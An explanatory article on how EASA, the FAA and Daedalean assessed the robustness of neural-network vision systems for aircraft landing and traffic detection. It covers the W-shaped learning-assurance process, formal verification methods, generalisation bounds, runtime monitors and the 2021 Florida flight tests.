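# Formal robustness analysis in EASA's studies of vision-based landing systems

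## The landing systems, the studies and what a robustness proof states

A vision-based landing system uses a camera and image-processing software to work out where an aircraft is relative to a runway, and passes that position to the pilot or the autopilot. Larger airports have used radio guidance for this for decades, but the Instrument Landing System (ILS) needs transmitters on the ground, and satellite navigation fails when someone jams or spoofs the signal. A camera avoids both problems, but the software that finds the runway in the picture is a neural network. This makes approval a problem, because the network learns its behaviour from labelled examples, and aviation authorities built their approval methods around rules written by engineers.

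The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment in the EU, began studying vision-based landing systems in 2019 with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software. Part of this work concerns robustness, which means keeping outputs acceptable when something disturbs the input or conditions worsen. Engineers can test for robustness by trying many inputs. They can also attempt formal verification, a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set, including untested ones.

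### From camera image to landing guidance

Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) describe each part of Daedalean's landing system in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*. They wrote for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) with small private aircraft in mind, and cite EASA figures showing that 41% of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during the landing phase.

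A forward-facing camera takes six 12.3-megapixel images a second. A neural network called the runway detector returns a box around each runway in the image. Conventional software then tracks the boxes from frame to frame with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction of motion with noisy measurements. The filter predicts where each box should appear next, matches the box to any new detection close to that place, and drops it after too many frames without a match. This keeps track of a runway through an occasional missed detection and removes one-off false detections.

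Once the pilot or the flight plan has selected a runway, the software enlarges its box to three times the size, crops the picture to that box and resizes the crop to 128 × 128 pixels. Another network, the runway extractor, takes the crop and returns six numbers: the two coordinates of the vanishing point where the runway's sides would meet, three angles, and the distance in pixels from that point to the threshold, the near end of the runway. Balduzzi and colleagues considered using the four corners of the runway instead, but noted that trees or weather can hide a corner and that a small error in placing one produces a large error in altitude.

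The extractor consists of four networks of the same design, each with about 2.25 million parameters. The developers trained them from different random starting points, and the system averages their outputs. Each network also estimates the uncertainty of its six output numbers, and disagreement among the four networks adds to the total uncertainty.

The steps after the extractor use no machine learning. A closed-form formula converts the six numbers into the aircraft's position and orientation. One camera cannot distinguish a wide runway far away from a narrow one nearby, so the formula also needs the runway's true width, which comes from a database. If the database width is 5% too large, the computed distance is also 5% too large, however well the networks perform. A second Kalman filter smooths the positions over time, and the system computes how far the aircraft is from the glide slope,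 the straight descending line it should follow. A pilot reads the deviation on a display much like an ILS indicator. In a fully autonomous aircraft, the autopilot would use the same numbers as control inputs.

All of this holds only within an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the component is meant to work. The aircraft must be between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles from the threshold, on an approach angle between 2.5° and 8°, and less than 5° off to the side. Visibility must exceed 4 km, the sun must be more than 5° above the horizon, and the runway must have a hard surface and clear markings. Monitors check for images that fall outside the domain. Some check simple properties such as brightness and contrast, and one raises an alert when the extractor's uncertainty is unusually high. The design needs these monitors because nobody can usefully predict a network's output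 on an image unlike those in its training data.

### Why ordinary software assurance does not fit

Most developers of airborne software follow DO-178C, a standard that authorities accept as a means of compliance (a method for showing that a requirement is met). Engineers write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level requirements, implement those in source code, and trace every item to the one above it. They review and test the code and measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercised.

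A trained network breaks this chain between the requirements and the code. No low-level requirement corresponds to any one of the 2.25 million parameters, and no reviewer can look at a parameter and judge it right or wrong. Structural coverage also stops being informative, because the code that runs a network is mostly loops of multiplication and addition. A single picture exercises nearly all of it, so full coverage shows almost nothing about whether the network finds runways. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* (2020) states that data-driven techniques in general "cannot be assessed through traditional approaches". *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) still describes DO-178 and DO-200B, the standard for aeronautical data, as insufficient because development now starts from data instead of requirements.

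Much of DO-178C still applies, even though it is insufficient on its own. Balduzzi and colleagues went through its objectives one group at a time and found that configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the authority carry over with nothing added. Planning, however, has to include a plan for the learning aspects of certification, along with standards for the data and the network design, and development has to produce datasets and a trained network as well as code. In verification, they would add an analysis of the network's performance, including its robustness, to the usual source code review, and would measure how well the data cover the operating conditions as well as structural coverage. They split the requirements the same way. "Execute an inference step in less than 5 ms" is a software requirement and stays under DO-178C. "Identify runways in images whose contrast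 is between 25 and 95" is a requirement on the network, and the engineers can only meet it through the choice of data and training.

The amount of evidence an authority expects depends on the design assurance level, which engineers assign from A to E according to the worst effect of a failure. Level A is for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous ones, C for major, D for minor, and E for those with no effect on safety. The level depends on how a system is used, so an extractor with the same weights may need modest evidence in one use and the strongest evidence aviation requires in another. When the landing system only advises a pilot in clear daylight, Balduzzi and colleagues put the guidance function at level C, since a pilot who gets wrong guidance can look out of the window and correct the approach. When the same function steers an autonomous aircraft, which they included only as an illustration,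 the level rises to A because an undetected error could make the aircraft fly into the ground. Runway detection stays at D in both uses, because an aircraft that fails to find the runway can land another way.

### The W-shaped process

EASA's answer to the gap is learning assurance, its name for the planned activities that give confidence in a component produced by training on data. EASA and Daedalean gave it a form in their 2020 report, the W-shaped process, which EASA described on publication as a key enabler for approving machine learning in safety-critical applications. The older V-shaped cycle runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. The W adds a second valley, so that engineers verify the network once as it leaves training and again as it will run on the aircraft. Balduzzi and colleagues follow it through these steps:

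1. In requirements management, engineers write the requirements for the learned component, including the conditions it must cope with.
2. In data management, they collect and label images and divide them into independent training, validation and test sets. Ideally a separate team builds the test set from the requirements alone, which also shows whether the requirements describe the operating conditions clearly enough.
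3. In learning process management, they fix the performance measures and target values, the candidate network designs and the training settings before training starts.
4. In model training, they fit candidates to the training set and compare them on the validation set, over many rounds. The test set stays out of reach, because repeated looks at it would turn it into training data.
5. Learning process verification sits at the middle peak of the W. Here engineers measure the chosen model on the test set, look for systematic failures, and study its robustness.
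6. In model implementation, they convert the trained model into the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft's computer. The conversion may store the parameters with fewer digits or remove some of them.
7. In inference model verification and integration, they repeat the earlier checks on the converted model, measure its running time and memory use, and test it together with the filters and monitors around it.
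8. In independent data and learning verification, they confirm that the test data stayed out of development and that the data match the requirements.
9. In requirements verification, they show that the finished component meets the requirements of the first step, as in any conventional project.

The process relies heavily on a generalisation bound, a statistical limit on how much worse a model does on unseen data from the same distribution than on the data used to measure it. Under a typical bound, with probability at least 1 − β over the choice of training data, the average error on new images exceeds the measured error by less than η. Engineers can shrink η by collecting more data. Because the bound concerns an average, a network could satisfy it and still fail badly on a rare image that differs by a few grey levels from one it handles correctly. A proof of robustness addresses that case.

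### The studies

EASA did much of this work through Innovation Partnership Contracts, in which its experts and a company examine a technology early in its development. The contract with Daedalean, which ran from July 2019 to March 2020, produced *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), which uses the landing system as its running example. The full report has 135 pages and the public extract has 104, so the full report may contain results that the extract omits.

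*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on the follow-up contract, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021. The application changed to visual traffic detection, which means spotting other aircraft with a camera. This change matters less for the runway detector, which Balduzzi and colleagues treat as the same kind of system (an object-detection network followed by a tracker), than for the extractor, which has no counterpart in traffic detection. The 2024 date is that of a reissue. According to the report's web page, the first public version left out, for confidentiality, an appendix on graphics processors, which Daedalean has since released.

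The FAA's project with Daedalean returned to landing and added flight tests. Its report is dated November 2021, but the FAA put it online only in May 2022 (AVweb, 2022), and people often cite it under the later year. EASA then took up formal methods with Collins Aerospace, an American avionics manufacturer, in the ForMuLA project (*Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*). It also commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project from the consulting firm Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA set MLEAP three topics: the completeness of data, guarantees of generalisation, and the robustness and stability of models.

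| Study | Partners | Application | Type of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoDANN, March 2020 | EASA, Daedalean | Visual landing guidance | Analysis of learning assurance and generalisation, with the landing system as example |
| CoDANN II, May 2021 (reissue January 2024) | EASA, Daedalean | Visual traffic detection | Analysis of implementation, explainability and safety assessment |
| FAA–Daedalean report, dated November 2021, online May 2022 | FAA, Daedalean | Visual landing guidance | Flight tests, error statistics on recorded images, hazard analysis |
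| ForMuLA, April 2023 | EASA, Collins Aerospace | Remaining useful life of mechanical bearings | Formal verification of a network |
| MLEAP, final report May 2024 | EASA, Airbus Protect, LNE, Numalis | Speech-to-text for air traffic control, drone collision avoidance, visual inspection in maintenance | Trials of methods and tools, on toy problems and then on the three applications |

Both landing studies predate EASA's formal-methods project, which concerned bearings rather than landing systems. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* still includes the landing system as a worked use case, and it lists robustness among the main challenges of machine learning.

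### What a robustness proof states

Let f be a network, x one particular input and x′ a disturbed version of it. A local robustness property fixes two numbers, ε and δ, and claims that

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ.

The double bars denote the size of a change. For images, this is usually the largest change in any single pixel value, so a perturbation budget of ε lets every pixel value shift by up to ε at the same time, in any combination. The tolerance δ limits how much the output may change in response. For the runway extractor, x would be the 128 × 128 crop with three colour values per pixel, or 49,152 numbers, and f(x) would be the six runway parameters. For the detector, x would have almost 37 million numbers, which partly explains why anyone seeking a proof would start with the extractor.

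Verification researchers call this property robustness, but in EASA's terms the formula expresses stability, meaning that small input changes cause only small output changes. EASA documents treat robustness in adverse conditions as a separate property. A small ε does not cover glare, fog or a wet runway, which change thousands of pixels by large amounts. Balduzzi and colleagues use "robustness" in a third sense, for test approaches with deliberately rough flying.

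Satisfying the formula also does not show that the network is accurate. The formula compares f(x′) with f(x), not with the true values, so a network that returned the same six numbers for every image would satisfy it with δ = 0. Each proof also covers only a small box of inputs around one image x, so proofs for a thousand approach images cover a thousand boxes and nothing between them. When the aircraft flies a little further, the runway's edge moves into pixels that previously showed grass, and the new image lies outside the old box. Choosing δ is also difficult because the extractor's outputs mix angles with distances in the image. A single tolerance means little unless engineers rescale the outputs, or carry them through the position formula and set the tolerance in feet and degrees.

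A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how a proof goes, and how it can fail for a property that is true. ReLU is the function that returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂,

and take x = (1, 0) with ε = 0.1. At x itself both neurons equal 1, so y = 0. Within the budget, x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. Both sums stay between 0.8 and 1.2, always positive, so the ReLUs change nothing and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. The true range of y is therefore [−0.2, 0.2].

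Interval analysis, the simplest automatic method, keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. It gives [0.8, 1.2] for both h₁ and h₂, and therefore [0.8 − 1.2, 1.2 − 0.8] = [−0.4, 0.4] for y, which is twice as wide as the true range. For y to reach 0.4, h₁ would have to be 1.2, which needs x₁ = 1.1, while h₂ was 0.8, which needs x₁ = 0.9. Interval analysis allows this impossible combination because it doesn't track that both neurons share the same inputs. With a tolerance of δ = 0.3, the property is true and no bad input exists, but interval analysis cannot prove it because 0.4 exceeds 0.3. The right verdict is "unknown".

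Interval analysis belongs to a family of methods called bound propagation or abstract interpretation. These tools push a whole set of inputs through the network layer by layer, and at each layer replace the exact set of possible values with a simpler shape that contains it. They are sound, meaning that they never declare a false property true, but in this basic form they are not complete, meaning that they cannot settle every property. Shapes that fit the exact set more closely give tighter bounds. If the tool keeps a linear formula for each neuron in terms of x₁ and x₂, the shared terms cancel and it recovers 2x₂ exactly. A linear method loses precision when a ReLU's input can take either sign, because it must replace the bent ReLU with straight lines above and below it. At ε = 0.6, x₁ + x₂ ranges from −0.2 to 2.2, and the method's upper limit for y is 1.3, against a true maximum of 1.2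 and an interval limit of 2.2. In a deep network these losses accumulate from layer to layer, and a larger budget lets more ReLU inputs take either sign.

Exact solvers remove the loss by treating each neuron that could be on or off as two cases. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, such as the well-known Marabou, looks for an input that satisfies the network's equations but violates the property. If it shows that no such input exists, the property holds. Mixed-integer programming instead gives each uncertain neuron a variable that is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on, then searches for the largest possible y. In the example at ε = 0.6 there are four combinations of on and off. One is impossible, because both neurons can be off only if x₁ is negative or zero, and the other three give a maximum of exactly 1.2. Assuming exact arithmetic, such solvers are sound and, given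 enough time, complete. However, n uncertain neurons can have 2ⁿ combinations, and deciding these properties for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. The outcome of a run therefore depends on the computing budget as well as on the network. Many current tools, including α,β-CROWN, start with linear bounds, which are quick to compute, and split into cases only where the bounds leave the question open.

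Statistical estimation does not prove the property, but it scales to networks of any size because it only needs to run them. The tester draws random inputs from the allowed box and counts violations. If 3,000 independent draws produce none, then with 95% confidence less than about 0.1% of the box violates the property, as measured by the sampling distribution the tester chose. This bounds only the size of the violating region, so the tester can miss a small one. For the two-neuron network with ε = 0.1, setting δ = 0.1999 makes the property false, because y reaches 0.2. But only 0.05% of the box violates it, and a thousand random points miss that region about six times in ten. A directed search that follows the slope of y would go straight to the edge and find the violation. On a large network, though, a directed search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists.

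## What the two EASA–Daedalean studies said about robustness

EASA and Daedalean built their case for neural networks mainly on statistics. In slides presenting the 2020 study, EASA calls the generalisation guarantee "a crucial characteristic" of learning assurance. Cima and colleagues list the study's major outcomes as the W-shaped process, an investigation of how networks generalise, and a way to account for networks in a safety assessment. Their list includes no proof of robustness. In their report, CoDANN II, the chapters on explainability, safety assessment and traffic detection also contain no formal verification run, so they give no verification tool, perturbation budget or computing time.

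The public version of CoDANN II is incomplete. The full report has 136 pages, and AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021) puts the first public extract at 113. For confidentiality, Daedalean and EASA removed the fault tree, the assignment of assurance levels, and the analysis of how the tracker works with the network.

When EASA (2021) announced CoDANN II, it wrote that the first project had shown that using neural networks in safety-critical applications was feasible. Whether the published argument extends to small disturbances of the input depends on what its statistical guarantee covers and what the monitors and filters around the network can catch.

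### The landing system and the traffic detector

The traffic detector of CoDANN II has the same basic design as the landing system of the 2020 study, with ordinary software before and after the neural network. In both systems the network handles one image at a time and has no memory. Cima and colleagues chose this design to keep the part that is hard to guarantee as small as possible. They contrast it with an "end-to-end" design, in which a network would turn camera images directly into movements of the elevators, rudder and ailerons. Their choice also helps with proving robustness, because the property then concerns one image and one output instead of a whole flight.

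The traffic detector looks for aeroplanes, helicopters and drones, including those without equipment to broadcast their position. Its camera produces frames of 4,290 × 2,800 pixels, about 12 megapixels. The preparation software masks out any part of the camera's own aircraft, normalises the colour values and cuts the frame into 54 tiles of 512 × 512 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so each tile has 786,432 input values, sixteen times as many as the runway extractor's crop.

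For each tile, the network returns a set of boxes, each with a category such as fixed-wing or rotorcraft and a confidence between 0 and 1. The robustness formula from the previous section suits the runway extractor, which always returns six numbers, but not this network, because a disturbed tile may produce three boxes where the original produced two. A proof would need a different property, for instance that the network still finds every aircraft it found in the original tile x, each in a box that overlaps the old one by at least a set amount, and reports no new aircraft.

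The detector has to work in daylight, from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset, in weather good enough for visual flight. It operates from 300 feet above the ground up to at least 15,000 feet, with up to 30° of pitch and 60° of bank. Cima and colleagues rate the consequences of its failures for two uses, one in which it advises a pilot and one in which it feeds a fully autonomous aircraft:

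| Failure | Advising a pilot | Fully autonomous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system stops working and gives a warning | Minor | Minor, or hazardous if another aircraft poses a threat |
| The system stops working without a warning, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| The system stops working without a warning, with a threat | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| The system gives misleading information, with a threat | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

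They also rate misleading information as catastrophic for the autonomous aircraft because it could trigger a dive close to the ground. For larger aircraft, authorities conventionally expect catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The network's share of that allowance would come from the fault tree, which is confidential. The tracker analysis is missing, but its published introduction assumes that the network's failure rates are known.

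### Small disturbances in CoDANN II

Cima and colleagues list robustness, generalisation and explainability among the properties that engineers may have to preserve when they convert a trained model to run on the aircraft's computer. They mention formal verification when discussing pruning, which removes the parts of a network that contribute least to its performance, and note that smaller models tend to suit formal verification better.

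When pruning removes an uncertain neuron, it halves the number of combinations an exact solver may have to check, because of the case-splitting described earlier. Deleting whole filters removes neurons, while deleting single weights scattered through the network leaves most neurons, and so most of the cases, in place. In one experiment that Cima and colleagues cite, researchers deleted whole filters from VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, which removed about 30% of its arithmetic operations. Its error on a standard set of small images went from 6.75% to 6.60%. These are average errors, so they do not show whether the pruned network reacts more or less strongly to small disturbances.

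The discussion of uncertainty briefly mentions adversarial attacks, which are deliberate searches for a small input change that makes the output wrong. A network always gives the same output for the same image, so engineers cannot estimate its uncertainty by running it again on that image. Cima and colleagues suggest running the network on copies of the image with added noise, a technique they relate to adversarial attacks. The spread of the outputs indicates the network's uncertainty for that image.

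Random noise is a weak test of stability when the input is this large. For example, the network's raw score for "aircraft" might change almost linearly close to one tile, with each of the 786,432 input values, on a scale from 0 to 1, moving the score by 0.001 per unit. If every value changes by one grey level, or 1/255, in the direction that lowers the score, the total drop is 786,432 × 0.001 / 255, or about 3.1. In a network that chooses between "aircraft" and "no aircraft", this is enough to lower a confidence of 90% to about 29%. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is about 0.0035, almost 900 times smaller. The score would therefore stay steady across a hundred noisy copies, even though a change of one grey level per value could remove the detection.

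This calculation only illustrates the scale of the effect, because real networks are not exactly linear and their sensitivity varies from pixel to pixel. Cima and colleagues use the same linear approximation to explain saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that influence an output most.

Another way to make a saliency map comes closer to a realistic disturbance. A rectangle filled with the image's average colour moves across a picture of a helicopter, hiding one small region at a time, and the network computes the probability that the picture contains a helicopter. In the report's three examples, the probabilities are 1.00, 0.91 and 0.99, so the network still detects the helicopter in all three. Cima and colleagues use the test to explain an output. As evidence of robustness, it covers only one picture and the rectangle positions they tried.

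They also describe methods that generate images from random noise by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise a chosen output, with a penalty that discourages unnatural pictures. An adversarial attack uses much the same procedure, but it starts from a real image and must stay within a perturbation budget. Cima and colleagues recommend generated images as a sanity check because the images might reveal, for example, that a network recognises helicopters by a brand logo. However, generated images do not establish an ε within which the network is safe.

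### The guarantee the studies rely on

A generalisation bound limits the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the error engineers measure on their own images and the average error over all the images the camera could take under the intended conditions. As their example, Cima and colleagues take the classical Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) bound. With probability at least 1 − β over the choice of N independent images,

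gap ≤ √( (d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/β)) / N ).

The number d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of points for which the models can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because a line can separate three points (not all in a row) in every possible way, but no set of four points allows this. A more flexible class can fit more random patterns in the data, so it needs more data before a low measured error is good evidence of a low error on new data.

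For a ReLU network with W weights and L layers, Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2019 that the VC dimension d grows at most in proportion to W × L × ln W. If the unknown constant of proportionality is set to 1, a modest network with one million weights and ten layers has a VC dimension of about 1.4 × 10⁸. To bring the gap down to 0.05, or five percentage points of error, the formula then requires about 5 × 10¹¹ images, which the landing system's camera would take roughly 2,600 years to collect at six images a second. Even 140 million images, one for each unit of VC dimension, would give a limit of 0.83, which is almost uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

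Testing on held-out images is far cheaper. If engineers fix the network first and then test it on N independent images that played no part in its development, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference between measured and true error to

√( ln(2/β) / (2N) ).

With 100,000 images and 99.9% confidence (β = 0.001), this comes to about 0.6 percentage points. The formula does not include the size of the network, because the test concerns one finished network instead of every network that training might have produced.

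The saving depends on engineers not using the test set to make choices, and Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on it needs careful control. If the engineers fix 20 candidate models in advance and want the limit to hold for all of them at once, the limit rises only from 0.62 to 0.73 points.

The images also have to be independent, and frames from one flight are not. An aircraft flying at 70 knots takes about 87 seconds to cross the landing system's operating range, from 2 nautical miles to 0.3, and its camera captures about 520 images in that time. 100,000 images therefore represent only about 190 approaches. If a cautious engineer counted each approach as one observation, the limit would rise from 0.6 to 14 percentage points.

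The studies still discuss bounds like the VC formula because these can use the training data and do not depend on how training went. Cima and colleagues stress the second advantage, since training usually runs on graphics processors with proprietary drivers, where strict assurance is difficult. A bound that depends only on the class of models, the data and the measured error avoids this problem if the final network belongs to that class.

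Cima and colleagues mention other bounds that depend less on the number of weights. Compression bounds apply when a much simpler network reproduces nearly the same outputs, and they count only the simpler network's parameters. PAC-Bayes bounds concern the average error of a distribution of networks, such as the trained one with random noise added to its weights. The bound is tighter if the error stays low despite the noise. Because this noise affects the weights and not the image, a good PAC-Bayes bound does not show that the network tolerates a disturbed input.

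They also expect that a bound for the converted network, which is usually simpler than the original, might need less data. A rough calculation supports this. If each of the million weights takes up 8 bits, there are 2 to the power of 8 million possible networks of that design. Because that number is finite, a standard bound for finite sets of models applies, and it requires about 1.1 billion images for a gap of 0.05, compared with some 500 billion under the VC formula. That is still far more than any flight-test campaign could collect, so a held-out test remains the practical choice.

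Even a perfect test result is far from enough to show that a network meets aviation's targets. If a network makes no mistakes on 100,000 independent images, engineers can conclude with 99.9% confidence that its error rate is below about 7 in 100,000. At six images a second, that limit still allows one or two wrong outputs per hour.

### What an average leaves open

The VC bound and the held-out test both give limits on average performance over one distribution of images. Cima and colleagues note that the network's outputs are correct on average, but individual outputs remain subject to statistical noise. They also warn that a good average can hide weak performance under some operating conditions.

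Suppose that a landing network errs on 1% of images overall, and that 2% of the images have a low sun in the frame. An error rate of 0.5% on ordinary images and 25.5% on low-sun images would produce that average. Cima and colleagues propose measuring the error separately on subsets, which would reveal this problem but give less precise estimates. A test set of 100,000 images contains only 2,000 with low sun, and the statistical limit for those is 4.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the full set.

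Their own detector had a systematic error of this kind. It mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter, apparently because the training pictures included the Robinson R66, whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped part. If cones are rare in the test data, such an error barely affects the average, but it recurs whenever a cone is in view.

Engineers cannot reach the scale of a local robustness proof by dividing the operating conditions into smaller and smaller subsets. The set of all tiles within one grey level of a given tile is so small, relative to everything the camera could photograph, that a test set will almost never contain a second image from it. Suppose two networks agree on every test image, but one also behaves well on all slightly disturbed copies of those images, while the other fails on a few disturbed copies of each. Their measured errors are identical, and their true average errors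 are almost identical. Engineers therefore cannot use a generalisation bound to distinguish the two networks, however many images they collect.

A supporter of the statistical approach could answer that the second network's failures hardly matter if the camera practically never takes the images that cause them. This argument works well for ordinary sensor noise, because real test images already contain realistic amounts of it, and a network that often failed because of it would do badly in the test. The argument is weaker for disturbances missing from the test data, such as a scratch on the lens or a new camera with a slightly different noise pattern. It fails against an attacker, who deliberately looks for images that make the network fail, including ones that would practically never occur by chance.

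Engineers can also combine proofs with statistics. Suppose they draw 10,000 independent images and a verification tool proves robustness, for a given ε, around 9,000 of them. Hoeffding's inequality then gives 99.9% confidence that the tool would succeed on at least 88% of images from the same distribution. This is still an average over images, but each image's result covers the worst case within ε. The real share of robust images could be higher, because the tool may fail to prove robustness for some images that are robust.

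### Monitors and filters

The statistical guarantee holds only if the images in flight come from the same distribution as those used in development. Cima and colleagues therefore consider it essential for the system to detect out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike those the network was built for. The simplest checks compare known quantities such as altitude, time of day and location with the planned operating conditions. Others measure the image's average brightness, its contrast (the standard deviation of its grey values) and its entropy, which indicates how much texture it contains. For traffic detection, they recommend measuring these separately in each part of the frame, since glare in one corner can hide an aircraft while the frame as a whole looks normal. They add that brightening a dark image does not solve the problem, because the corrected image may still contain less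 information than one taken in good light.

More elaborate checks compress the image. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that reduces an image to a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. If the reconstruction is poor, the image is probably unlike the training data. A check on these compressed descriptions can show that the images have the wrong distribution, but it cannot show that they have the right one, because images can differ in ways the descriptions leave out. Cima and colleagues acknowledge that such tests give no definite yes or no, and they ask developers to estimate how often the tests would accept an unsuitable image.

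These checks suit adverse conditions such as fog or darkness, which EASA's documents treat under robustness, but they are much less suited to stability. If every pixel value changes by at most one grey level, average brightness and contrast also change by at most one level, so both checks pass even if the change removes a detection.

The network's confidence could serve as another warning signal if it is calibrated, meaning that outputs with a confidence of 70% are right 70% of the time. Cima and colleagues cite research showing that modern networks are often poorly calibrated, and describe ways to rescale the confidences afterwards. But calibration is also an average over many images, so a network can be perfectly calibrated over its operating conditions and still be wrong with high confidence on a particular disturbed tile.

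Another approach relies less on the network and more on a monitor that can overrule it. ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft, describes an architecture in which a monitor checks the complex function and a switch transfers control to a simple recovery function when something goes wrong. EASA does not accept the standard as a means of compliance. Cima and colleagues discuss an automated taxiing system of this kind that uses a neural network to follow the runway centreline. The monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation put it too far off course, if a conventional vision algorithm's output differs greatly from the network's, or if an autoencoder flags the image.

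A taxiing aircraft can stop, although that may not be safe on an active runway, and many functions have no such simple fallback. Cima and colleagues also object that recognising a dangerous situation can be as hard as the original task. Detecting another aircraft on the runway, for example, requires a vision system. Switching between controllers can also cause unexpected behaviour, and even a perfect monitor would only detect failures, not make the network perform its function. They conclude that the network, tracker and out-of-distribution monitor should together receive a high assurance level, and that adding a recovery system of this kind should not lower it. This makes the evidence for the network itself more important.

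The remaining protection is filtering over time. A filter can reject an isolated wrong output, but it relies on assumptions about the errors. The landing system's Kalman filter assumes that they average zero, have a known spread and are uncorrelated from one image to the next. Cima and colleagues describe two kinds of error. The first is an isolated fault in the network, where changing a single pixel might be enough to restore a correct output. They argue that such an error on one frame should not make an error on the next more likely, because the next frame is slightly different. The second kind occurs where training data were scarce or the task is harder, and these errors tend to occur on several frames in a row.

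Suppose a network misses the runway in 1% of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of six misses in a row starting at a given image, or a full second without a detection, is one in a trillion. If each miss raises the chance of a miss on the next image to 90%, the chance of six in a row is about 0.6%.

The argument that isolated faults are harmless therefore depends on consecutive images being different enough. This is least certain in the most dangerous case for traffic detection, an aircraft on a steady collision course. The aircraft stays at almost the same position in the image and grows slowly, so consecutive tiles look much alike. A scratch or speck of dirt on the lens also disturbs every frame in the same place. In such cases, a fault triggered by a single pixel may last for many frames, and a filter designed for independent errors will assign more confidence to the wrong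 answer.

Systematic errors are a further difficulty because a generalisation bound limits only the average size of the errors. That limit is always above zero, so it cannot show that positive and negative errors cancel out. Cima and colleagues recommend testing separately whether the mean error is zero. If it is not, they suggest improving the training data, or identifying the conditions where the bias occurs and handling them by other means. If a landing network consistently placed the vanishing point slightly too high, the Kalman filter would not remove that bias, however many frames it combined.

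## Flight tests of Daedalean's landing system for the FAA

A bias of this sort appeared when Daedalean flew the landing system for the FAA on the Atlantic coast of Florida on 31 March 2021. On one runway the system slightly underestimated the aircraft's distance and altitude because the database had the wrong runway width. An analysis of the network alone would have missed this error. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the flights, then take the system through the W-shaped process using images Daedalean had already collected. The FAA wanted the results to inform its certification policy.

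### Two flights, eighteen approaches

Avidyne, an avionics company that works with Daedalean, supplied the aircraft, an experimental Cessna 182, according to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), which carries a company press release. A single camera under the right wing sent images to an onboard computer with a graphics processor, and a tablet in the cabin displayed the guidance. Two FAA observers checked whether the outline on the screen matched the real runway, how far away the system detected the runway, and whether it lost it again.

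The flight tests used a prototype. Daedalean had not finished the out-of-distribution detection, so it was off. The computer was also too slow to run the runway detector on every image and ran it only once every 1.4 seconds. Between detections, the software estimated the runway's position from the rotation of the image.

| Flight and conditions | Runway | Approaches in the training data | Test approaches | Result in the main text |
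| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, midday, clear with scattered clouds | Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Guidance on all four, with brief losses on two that included deliberate sharp turns |
| 1, same conditions | Vero Beach 12L | None | 4 | Guidance on two, none on the other two |
| 2, low sun and severe glare | Vero Beach 12R | None | 3 | Guidance on all three |
| 2, dusk | Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Guidance, starting closer to the runway as the light faded |

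Each flight also ended with a landing at Melbourne, Florida, on a runway for which the training data included four approaches. The first landing, on a steep 8° glide slope, went well. On the second, in low light, the detector did not find the runway.

The two approaches without guidance at Vero Beach failed because the airport has parallel runways, and the wrong one came into view first. The system's uncertainty rose so high that it withheld guidance, as its designers intended. While the aircraft was cruising between airports, the system also briefly tracked a river that looked like a runway, with two bridges resembling the runway's ends.

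In the evening, the distance at which guidance started fell from 1.4 nautical miles but stayed above 1 nautical mile. Balduzzi and colleagues count this as useful guidance in poor conditions, but the FAA pilots commented that in the evening the system failed to detect a runway they could see. The camera had a fixed aperture and a 5-millisecond exposure limit, so its pictures were darker than the view from the cockpit. The approaches during and after sunset were outside the operational design domain.

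Reliable success rates for seen and unseen runways cannot be calculated from the public report. The main text counts 18 approaches plus the two final landings. The appendix plots 20 approaches, 11 on the first flight and nine on the second, and labels all nine as Vero Beach. Its captions note problems on eight of the 20. The system briefly lost the runway on three approaches, and on two the runway width in the database caused errors in distance and height. On another it found no track, and on the remaining two it locked on to something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance.

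Balduzzi and colleagues write that the current version, with out-of-distribution detection, easily recognises the situation in those last two cases. They had not yet flown this version. Their evidence is a test on recorded images, including false detections from real flights, in which the detector reached 98.6% precision and 96.4% recall.

According to the press release, the system detected a runway outside the training set from almost 5 km. Guidance starts later than detection: on the approach that Balduzzi and colleagues plot in the main text, to a runway in the training data, it started at about 1.9 nautical miles (3.5 km) and stayed within 0.3° of the GPS track for most of the descent. The system measures this angle from a point 1,000 metres beyond the threshold, so 0.3° is about 24 metres of height at the start of the operating range and 8 metres at the end.

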